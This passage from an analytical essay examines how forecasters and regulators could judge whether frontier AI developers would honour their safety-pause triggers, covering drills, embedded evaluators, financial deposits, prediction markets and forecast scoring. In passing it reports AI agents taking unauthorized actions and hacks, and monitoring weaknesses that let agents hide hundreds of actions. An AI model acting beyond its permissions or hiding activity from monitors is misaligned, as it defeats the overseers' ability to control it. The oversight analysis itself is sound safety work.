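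| Income that depends on the newest models | Down | 0.7 | Near 1 if the company has enough cash for the whole pause |
| A close rival that seems unlikely to stop | Down | 0.6 | Near 1 if the rival's own stop is verified |

A forecaster should not multiply all the ratios in the column. Using 6 for the costly stop and applying every favourable ratio would raise a 25% estimate to 97%, far more confidence than any developer's record supports. The base rate already reflects some of the evidence in the unfavourable rows. The estimate for an open-ended pause is as low as 17% partly because it includes companies that depended on the product in question, so a forecaster who starts there should not also apply the full 0.7 for income.

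Some of these indicators both reflect the decision and influence it. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy gave them to prevent a shipment, but he was more likely to give them if one was coming, so a mechanical calculation would treat them as evidence of a shipment. For such events, Zlotnick suggests imagining that the odds were even beforehand and estimating directly what they would be afterwards. If a new law would move a forecaster from 50% to 67%, the law's likelihood ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.

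Evidence also loses value with age. Zlotnick wrote that governments' past words and actions become less informative as they make new decisions and reconsider old ones. A stop that hurt the company should count for less if it happened before the company had public shareholders, or under a different chief executive, than if it happened last month.

### Is the event too rare for a useful number?

A sceptic could say that the arithmetic makes guesses look more precise than they are. No developer has yet faced a long, open-ended stop that its own rule plainly required, and the decision may rest with one chief executive and a few colleagues. They may have already decided privately, in which case the true probability is close to 0% or 100%, and the 24% reflects only the forecaster's uncertainty.

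The sceptic is right to doubt the precision of these estimates. Fisk's six analysts differed by up to 65 percentage points, even though they worked for the same agency. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes later CIA work on possible wars, which combined the odds method with a panel of experts. It acknowledges that such a model is much simpler than an expert's mental model. When only a few people make the decision, a single resignation can also make a careful estimate obsolete.

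But the CIA used these methods on decisions by small groups of foreign leaders because it had to give warnings, even about rare events. Zlotnick replied to critics that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, only less visibly, and that people have always put numbers on uncertain events when they accept a bet. Carlsmith also gave numbers, because he thought they showed what he believed better than phrases like "significant risk" and made it easier for others to disagree.

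A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose it is considering a law that would let inspectors halt dangerous training. The law would cost $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of harm if the developer carried on past its trigger. It is worth passing if the chance of the developer carrying on is above 20%, so the chance of it honouring the trigger is below 80%. A government that rejects the law as too expensive is acting as if the developer has a more than 80% chance of honouring the trigger.

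A rough number is good enough for this decision because every estimate for the invented developer is well below the dividing line of 80%. If the law would prevent only $1.5 billion of harm, the line would fall to about 33%. The double counting would then change the decision, because the government would reject the law on the estimate of 49% but pass it on the corrected estimate of 29%.

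## How could a developer's willingness to pause be tested in advance?

Forecasters could rely less on judgement if they could watch a developer pause before it reached its trigger. Real pauses give only some evidence, because the developer chooses when they begin and many coincide with repairs. The table lists five tests that outsiders could arrange or check, roughly in order of how much they would burden the developer.

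| Test | Who runs it | What they observe | Stages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check | An auditor or regulator | Whether a named person can stop a run, and who can restart it | Stopping, in part |
| Drill | An outside evaluator, helped by one or two insiders | Whether staff act on a simulated result, how fast they stop a real run, and who restarts it | Recognition, stopping and, briefly, staying stopped |
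| Lower thresholds | The developer, while outsiders measure the model | Whether a modest capability leads to a short real pause | All four |
| Evaluators with access to decisions | An independent organisation inside the company | Meetings, draft assessments and proposed amendments | All four, but mainly recognition and intact terms |
| Forfeit | A trustee holding the money, and independent judges | Whether the developer accepts the penalty, and later whether it stops | Intact terms, stopping and staying stopped |

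### Can a named person stop a run?

An auditor can begin by asking who could stop the company's largest training run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The auditor can then phone that person without warning, watch them log in, and confirm that their account has permission to stop the run. The auditor should also find out who can restart the run and whether they need anyone's consent. The check takes a day or two and does not interrupt training.

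OpenAI might have failed such a check before September, when an automatic stop didn't work and staff were unsure whether to stop the run by hand. But almost any company can pass once it has thought about the question, so a pass is very weak evidence of willingness. The auditor could learn slightly more by asking the chief executive to sign a letter promising that the named person may stop a run without approval and will not be penalised for a false alarm, since an executive who wants to control every stop would be reluctant to sign.

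### Drills with a real stop

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts is a good basis for a drill because it sets a time limit. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and it pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. Unless those teams can rule out a false alarm, a run should therefore stop within about an hour of detection.

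An outside evaluator could plant signs of a model escape in a real training run and time each step of the company's response. If the company announces the drill, the evaluator mostly learns whether the equipment and instructions work. If only one or two insiders know about it, the evaluator can also see whether staff wait for a manager, or whether a researcher with a deadline persuades the others that the alert is false. The run has to actually stop, but the stop can be short, since six hours would set a three-month run back by about 0.3%.

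A safety framework's trigger usually works slowly, through test results that go to senior leaders. An evaluator could give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group realistic but invented results showing that a model had reached the Critical capability threshold, then see whether the group recommended a halt and whether the chief executive ordered one. This drill would be harder to keep secret than one that tests a quick decision by staff, because leaders would question the team that supposedly ran the tests and would probably discover the truth within a day. Unannounced drills are therefore much better suited to testing staff than executives, whose decisions matter more to a long pause.

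No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a drill like either of these. The closest exercise took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The 30-minute rule can't help with activity that never raises an alert, and CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported the researchers' estimate that only 75% to 94% of the relevant agent activity was eligible for monitoring.

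The researchers assessed the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage has probably improved. In March, METR had published a report on a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic that also uncovered new weaknesses. Both exercises tested whether an alarm would go off, which is part of the recognition stage, but neither was designed to test what managers would do afterwards.

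### Lower thresholds that require short pauses

A developer could add smaller triggers below its main one. The fictional company that promised to halt a model able to break into well-defended systems might test each model on ten such systems. If the model broke into one, the company would stop training for three days. If it broke into three, the company would stop for two weeks, and if it broke into six, the full halt would apply. Outsiders might then see the company make two real stops before the full halt, which matters most.

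This tests all four stages. The period between the first and second pauses would be especially informative, because the company's leaders would then know how inconvenient a pause was, and an unwilling company would be tempted to amend the next threshold.

A company could avoid disruption by scheduling the pauses between training runs, so outsiders should choose the starting date within an agreed period. Models may also improve too quickly for the scheme to work. If one model breaks into none of the systems and the next breaks into seven, the company goes straight to the full halt without any rehearsal.

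### Evaluators who can see decisions being made

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators. These evaluators could do more than any drill to show how a developer treats an inconvenient result, but only if they can see the developer's decision as well as the model.

Anthropic has gone further so far. By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the access Anthropic had promised, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November.

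Anthropic withholds legally privileged information, customer data and the design of its models from METR. A discussion about whether a trigger applied would probably involve lawyers, so Anthropic could withhold the most revealing conversation from METR without breaking their agreement.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' intentions, is one of the four organisations in the November agreements set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and they may explain publicly what limited their work. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that they can speak only to employees OpenAI selects. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can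 establish it independently, but they can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

According to thezvi, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function. The closest to such a check is a study planned for early 2027 by Transluce, a research organisation that will already have examined OpenAI's alignment tests. For about eight weeks, Transluce would receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That could provide evidence about whether OpenAI would withhold a model, but not about whether it would stop training.

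GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns. Continuous assessment matters here because a company can behave well during a four-month visit. GovAI would begin with agent monitoring, security controls and alignment, so to test willingness to pause, evaluators would also need early drafts of risk assessments, notice of proposed amendments, and private interviews with staff, which METR has requested. If a company's scientists wrote that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, but the final report placed the model below the threshold, evaluators could ask who changed the wording and why.

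The evaluators must also be financially independent enough to risk offending the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that they should not own shares in the developer they assess. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's assessment. Accenture may do good work, but a forecaster should give less weight to a favourable report from a business partner than to one from METR.

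The negotiations are weak evidence of a developer's willingness to pause. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. A company might resist publication to hide a broken promise, but it might equally fear that evaluators would pass trade secrets to a rival.

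### Putting money or legal rights at stake

A developer could deposit money with an independent trustee and lose it if judges found that it had reached its trigger and carried on. If a breach would save Anthropic $8 billion and the judges had an even chance of establishing it, the deposit would have to exceed $16 billion to deter the breach. Anthropic could afford this after its share sale, though few smaller developers could.

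The deposit is a good signal because it would cost an unwilling developer far more than a willing one. The trustee could invest the money in government bonds and pass on the interest, so a developer that kept its promise would lose little. If that developer saw a 5% chance that the judges would wrongly rule against it, its expected loss on $16 billion would be $0.8 billion, compared with $8 billion for a developer that planned to carry on.

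A company could also give up the legal right to weaken its trigger without a year's notice, which would directly protect the second stage. Or it could sign a contract that let a named outsider ask a court to order the pause. The court might take weeks to rule, and training could continue in the meantime, but the company could no longer escape the duty to pause by publishing a new policy.

A government could demand a deposit or compulsory drills when it settles a case. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general claimed that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that accepted such terms under legal pressure would reveal less about its intentions than one that volunteered, although the penalty would give both the same reason to stop.

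### What is a pass worth?

Suppose a willing developer passes an unannounced drill 95% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time. The unwilling developer usually passes because a few hours' delay does it little harm and a failure would look bad. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so five independent passes multiply the odds that the developer is willing by about 2.4. A single failure has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, so it cuts those odds to a quarter.

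For the invented developer with a 24% chance of honouring its trigger, the results would be:

| Drill results | Change in the odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | × 1.19 | 27% |
| Five passes | × 2.4 | 43% |
| Four passes and one failure | × 0.50 | 14% |
| One failure | × 0.25 | 7% |

This developer would have to pass seven drills in a row to raise the probability that it is willing to pause above 50%. Five straight passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because an unwilling developer with an 80% chance of passing each drill would pass all five about a third of the time (0.80^5 ≈ 0.33). A willing developer would fail at least one of five drills about 23% of the time, so a regulator should not treat one failure as proof of bad faith.

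The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. If the company learns the routine from the first drill and then cannot fail, the next four passes add no evidence and the estimate stays at 27%. Evaluators can reduce this problem by changing the scenario, the team and the time of day, but the same chief executive will be in charge each time.

The evaluator should also consider why a drill failed. If a pager had a flat battery, the evaluator should repeat the drill and leave the odds that the developer would honour a pause almost unchanged. Those odds should fall by more than three-quarters if a manager understood the alert and ordered staff to keep training.

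A test that demands more of the developer needs fewer repetitions. Suppose 85% of willing developers would complete a two-week pause at a lower threshold, compared with 35% of unwilling ones. One completed pause would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.35, or 2.4, about the same as five drills combined. These percentages are judgements, but they imply that the invented developer would complete such a pause about 47% of the time, close to the earlier estimate of 46% for a two-week stop.

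### Do drills predict conduct under real pressure?

Banking and nuclear power have much more experience of such tests, and their record is mixed. In a bank stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive. European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010, and seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the next round in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Investors mainly feared that a European government would default on its debts, and neither test included a default.

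A developer's drills could have the same weakness if every scenario ended with a repair that engineers understood. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who said it was hard to ensure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings". He meant tests of AI models, but the European tests suggest that the same is true of institutions.

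The American stress test of 2009 was more successful, mainly because regulators acted on the results. They found that ten of the 19 largest banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, and made those banks raise it, with government money available if investors refused. Because the banks were better capitalised beforehand, regulators did not need to predict how they would behave in a crisis. A regulator could similarly bar a developer that failed a drill from starting its next large training run until it passed.

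Japanese nuclear operators held regular emergency drills before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the drills had not prepared staff for losing almost all power at several reactors for days. The accident also showed that a chain of command can fail under real pressure. On the second day, an executive of TEPCO, the plant's owner, told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping. His disobedience helped to cool the reactor, but an executive who wanted to continue training a model could ignore a stop order just as easily.

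These failures are famous, and exercises that prepared people well get much less attention, so the cases probably make drills look worse than they are. Given these cases, a forecaster still has good reason to trust a drill only for emergencies that resemble it.

### Ability, willingness and rehearsal for show

The main objection to drills is that they test a developer's ability to stop but not its willingness. Everyone involved knows or will soon learn that training will restart, so nobody has to choose between safety and the company's future. The objection is largely right, which is why passing a drill has a ratio of only 1.19 in the example.

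Drills are still useful, because a developer that is willing to pause can fail to do so through confusion. A company that has stopped its largest run within an hour on five occasions also cannot later claim that stopping was technically impossible. Drills can test willingness a little if evaluators hold them when a stop is most unwelcome, such as the week before a launch. If a company refuses to stop for six hours then, it is unlikely to accept a six-month pause.

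A developer might also rehearse for show. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen details of a mock attack before it took place. Their good performance was therefore poor evidence of how they would handle a real one. To prevent this, the evaluator should choose the date and scenario, limit knowledge of the plan to people who won't take part, and publish failures as well as passes. OpenAI's pilots would not meet the last condition if the company could redact the evidence behind a failure.

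Frequent drills might also lead staff to stop taking alerts seriously. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the same plant and reached the building that stored its highly enriched uranium. Guards responded slowly, partly because they were used to false alarms. If a developer held 12 unannounced drills in a year with one real emergency, 12 of the 13 alerts would be drills. With two drills, the share would fall to two in three. OpenAI's rule offers some protection, because it expects staff in doubt to pause however many earlier alerts were false.

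People may also mistake a drill for the real thing. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii misunderstood an unannounced exercise and warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. At a listed company such as Anthropic, a leaked message that training had stopped could move the share price before anyone explained that it was a drill. The company should prepare a public statement in advance and bar insiders who know about the drill from trading its shares until it ends.

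## How can forecasts of a pause be scored before a trigger is reached?

A forecast that a developer has a 24% chance of honouring its trigger can't be scored until the developer reaches the trigger, which may take years or never happen. The forecaster can also predict related events that happen sooner, and others can score those predictions.

### Public forecasts so far

On the Metaculus question described earlier, about a pause of "all training runs above a certain size", the median forecast was 4% in January 2025 and 2.5% in June. By October, with little time left for a pause, it was 0.1%. None of the three companies appears to have announced such a pause before the question closed at the end of 2025, so the correct answer was no.

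Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was a play-money market with the same criteria, under which "the length of the pause does not matter". In May 2025, traders put the probability of an announcement at 12%, nearly five times the Metaculus figure a month later. Part of the gap may exist because a trader who bets against an overpriced long shot earns little and waits months for it.

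OpenAI's September 2026 pause would probably have met these criteria if it had come before the deadline. It covered training of the company's most capable models, OpenAI cited safety, and 11 days was long enough. The August pause is harder to judge, partly because OpenAI had not yet started the largest run it held back, and some judges would say a company cannot pause a run before it begins.

Anthropic's summer pause would not have counted as a full pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it covered only some training environments, while Anthropic added real-time monitoring and strengthened the isolation of its tests.

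Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets out much looser terms for a real-money contract. The contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. OpenAI's August pause easily fits that wording, yet in June 2026 traders gave only a 13% chance of a pause before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* records one trader's complaint in January that companies routinely pause work over safety concerns. But Kalshi verifies the outcome from The New York Times, so traders were also betting on whether that newspaper would report a pause.

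By February 2026, traders had exchanged only about $27,000 on that contract, so its price may reflect the opinions of just a few people. By comparison, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported $6 million on a single question about when Anthropic would list its shares.

Other questions cover narrower or vaguer events. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked on Metaculus whether developers would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* also counts delayed releases and had attracted three traders. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027* covers only promises. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the highest probability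 of all, from another real-money exchange.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Would OpenAI's 2026 stops have met the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of all training above a certain size, before 2026 (Metaculus) | 2.5% | June 2025 | September's probably, August's arguably |
| The same (Manifold) | 12% | May 2025 | The same |
| Pause of a model over dangerous capabilities, before 2025 (jleibowich and will_aldred) | Resolved no for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | January 2025 | The August stops on Astra work probably |
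| Pause of any model or AI research, before 2027 (Kalshi) | 13% | June 2026 | Yes |
| Pause or limit by a major technology company, before 2027 (Manifold) | 25% | Undated | Probably |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 (24/7 Wall St.) | 40% | October 2026 | No, Anthropic only |
| A chief executive commits to limits on AI autonomy, before 2027 (Metaculus) | 10% | July 2026 | No |

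The October bet shows how much the wording matters. On 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a training delay of more than a month. That delay counts as a pause only if "pause" includes starting a training run late.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

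| Forecast | Score if no pause happens | Score if a pause happens | Expected score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

As the last column shows, squaring gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

On a single question, though, the worse forecaster often gets the better score. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 20%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 2.5%. There is an 80% chance that no pause occurs and the second forecaster scores better. That outcome would be only weak evidence for the 2.5% forecast, because the second forecaster gave it a 97.5% chance and the first gave it 80%. A pause would be stronger evidence, favouring the 20% forecast by 8 to 1, but the first forecaster might still have reached 20% by bad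 reasoning.

Scoring more questions makes it easier to identify the better forecaster, but the improvement is slow. If every event had a true chance of 20% and all were independent, the forecaster who always said 20% would have the better average score about 62% of the time after ten questions and about 95% of the time after 50. Frontier developers have faced far fewer than 50 triggers.

A good score also means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores. Anyone who gives 2% to every dramatic event will have an excellent average, because most dramatic events don't happen. Forecasters therefore have to answer the same questions on the same dates, because a forecast of 0.1% in October 2025 needed much less foresight than one of 4% in January.

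### Questions that settle within months

A forecaster can build a track record faster with questions about the stages of honouring a trigger. The table gives four such questions that would resolve by mid-2027.

| Question | How judges would settle it | Stage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI loosen a duty to stop before its next flagship release, or by 30 June 2027 if that comes first? | Compare the old and new texts | Intact terms | Vague wording |
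| If a new flagship fails a safety test, will its release slip by at least 30 days? | Company statements and earlier reports of the launch date | Stopping | Outsiders rarely know the planned date or the result |
| Will Anthropic's delay in training its next model last beyond 31 January 2027? | Company statements and outside evaluators | Staying stopped | Training starts in private |
| Will Anthropic publish its next Risk Report by 28 February 2027? | Date of publication | Recognition, slightly | Almost any developer would do so |

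For the first question, the earlier rate of 0.43 clear loosenings per developer per year gives about a 19% chance in six months. The forecast should probably be higher because OpenAI is already rewriting its framework.

The second question needs a rule about whose explanation counts. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, named two areas in which the model had got worse. But according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Judges should ask whether the model failed a named test and whether the release was then delayed, which are both easier to check than a motive.

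The date in the last row comes from Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, counting from the August report. Publishing on time would not show that a report's contents were sound, since Williams and Freund note that these reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

### Which answers would change the final forecast?

A question is useful for the final forecast if its answer is likely to differ between developers that would honour a trigger and developers that would not. The forecaster can work out in advance how much each answer would change the estimate.

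The invented developer has a 24% chance of honouring its trigger. The earlier estimate was that 20% of developers that would honour a trigger loosen it within a year, compared with 50% of the others. If this developer loosens its trigger within a year, the chance that it would honour it falls to 11%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 34%. The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 11 percentage points.

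Suppose that 98% of the developers that would honour a trigger publish a required report on time, and so do 95% of the others. A punctual report raises the estimate only from 24% to just under 25%. A late report lowers it to 11%, but late reports are so unlikely that the average change is about 1 point. The question about loosening is therefore roughly ten times as useful, though it is harder to settle.

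Questions with little bearing on the trigger can still be used to test a forecaster. Someone whose 90% forecasts about reports and release dates come true only 60% of the time is overconfident, and readers should discount that person's forecast of a pause as well. A good record is weaker evidence than a bad one, because someone can predict release dates well without knowing what a chief executive would do under unfamiliar pressure. Drills have much the same limitation.

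### When the condition may never occur

The final forecast is whether the developer will honour the trigger if a model reaches it. If no model does, the question is void and no forecast is scored. A prediction market can then cancel the trades and return the money.

Forecasters can instead answer two questions that will settle whether or not a model reaches the trigger: whether a model will reach it by a certain date, and whether a model will do so and the developer will then honour it. If a forecaster answers 40% and 10%, the implied probability that the developer honours the trigger once it is reached is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Small errors matter much more when the trigger is unlikely to be reached. Answers of 4% and 1% also imply 25%, but raising the second answer by one percentage point doubles the result to 50%. If no model reaches the trigger, the answer to both questions is no, and the scores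 can't be used to judge whether the 25% was right.

Asking the same conditional question about several developers and several lower thresholds makes it more likely that some of the conditions will occur. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a template for such questions. The template specifies the condition, the outcome and how severe it must be, the deadline, the places or people covered, and the part the model must play in causing the outcome. His example is whether an incident would kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI released GPT-7 without stronger biological safeguards. For a pause, the last element would be whether the developer stopped because of the trigger. The model resolution criteria also require this.

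The forecast depends on the exact condition. Requiring the developer to announce that it has reached the trigger excludes every developer that conceals this. For the invented developer, the four-stage estimate is 20% if outside judges decide whether the model has reached the trigger, but 29% if the developer has admitted it.

A company can also change the threshold that defines the condition. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* gave a 20% chance that Anthropic would report reaching that safety level before the first half of 2027. They gave a 50% chance that it would do so before the first half of 2028 but only 48% before the second half of that year, which is inconsistent because anything that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the system of thresholds that the question depended on.

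An older market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, concerned a pause of at least a month. A trader asked how it would resolve if Anthropic dropped those commitments. The question proved relevant when Anthropic rewrote the RSP in 2026, so the model resolution criteria fix the wording in advance.

The condition should also specify whether expected progress counts. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, an automated forecast, reported that Anthropic declared in its amended prospectus of 10 November that its threshold for AI research had been met. Anthropic reportedly based this on expected progress, not on what its current models could do. A question about the company's own determination might therefore already have been settled, even though a question about what a current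 model can do would remain open.

### Related outcomes and secret pauses

Twenty scored questions may provide much less information than 20 independent ones. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to several of the company's stops, so a forecaster who expected such an incident could have got many answers right from that one expectation. If the outcomes of 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is about as informative as that of three independent questions (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3). Forecasters should therefore spread their questions across companies, years and kinds of decision.

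Judges can also settle a question wrongly because a company has kept a pause secret. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it was over, so a question that closed on 15 August 2026 would have resolved no, although the pause had happened. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also disclosed its summer pauses afterwards. The extra year for evidence in the model criteria reduces this problem. Judges should distinguish a question about whether a company pauses from one about whether it announces a pause, since a company could keep its promise to pause without announcing it.

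### What insiders know and can change

In 2023, AI researchers who knew about a planned public statement on the risk of extinction from AI revealed it through their bets more than a week before its release. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* recounts that the Center for AI Safety, which was preparing the statement, asked Manifold to delete the market. Insiders' trades can make prices more accurate, and *Mantic Monday* argues that such trades are bad for other traders but good for people who want information.

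That argument is weaker when an insider can decide the outcome. Under Kalshi's loose terms, a chief executive could order a two-day pause on one minor model and win a bet. American regulators have raised a similar concern about bets on what Donald Trump will say. In July, a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 from bets tied to Trump's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. Kalshi bars the developers' employees and anyone with inside information from trading on its pause contract. This rule reduces the risk of manipulation but also excludes the people who know most.

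*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests that a developer could instead run a market for its own staff on whether a pause will happen, and notify them if one is likely within a year. Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies have tried internal markets with mixed success. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) notes that all of these trials were small, and markets become more accurate with more bettors. Abaluck would fix this by giving employees money that they must use for trading.

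A prediction market among a developer's staff could be especially good at showing whether they think a model is close to its trigger. It would be less reliable on whether the chief executive will order a stop, because few employees know what the chief executive plans to do, and those who do may not want to reveal it. Staff might also hesitate to bet that their employer will break its word, so an outside body should run the market and keep the bets anonymous. At a listed company, the prediction market's prices might move the share price, and anyone who saw them might have to stop trading the shares.

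Abaluck also proposes forecasts by AI models. A government or independent agency would give several models read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months if the work continued. A high enough estimate would lead the regulator to step in, most naturally by ordering a pause, which would end once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen and people had audited the developer. To protect trade secrets, the models would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities, along with explanations for the regulator.

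Abaluck's proposal is mainly attractive here because it would take the recognition stage out of the developer's hands. He would first require the forecasting models to do well at predicting frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results for unreleased models. On public questions, he finds that the best models now have Brier scores similar to those of the median forecaster from the general public, but worse than those of people with proven records. Inside information might close that gap, though nobody has yet shown that it does. Because a developer might hide documents from the evaluators, he recommends audits and criminal penalties for wilful concealment.

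His models would forecast harm, which is a different task from predicting whether a developer will stop voluntarily. Code and research notes could show how close a model is to its trigger, but a chief executive may not have written down, or even made, a decision about what to do next. Draft risk assessments and proposed amendments would probably be more useful than the code for predicting that decision.

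### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change what the developer does. A forecast of a 40% chance of a pause might lead a company to plan for one, which would make pausing easier, or lead researchers to join a rival, which would make it harder. If a forecast that a company will probably break its promise shames its leaders into keeping it, or persuades a government to require the pause by law, the forecaster will get a bad score even though the warning helped bring about the pause.

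It is better for forecasters to publish and date their estimates, and to state the laws and policies they assume, than to seal the estimates until the question settles. Sealing could prevent a forecast from influencing the outcome, but nobody could use it as a warning. If a government later requires the developer to stop, judges can void the forecast of whether it would stop voluntarily and score a separate one, made at the same time, of whether it would stop for any reason.
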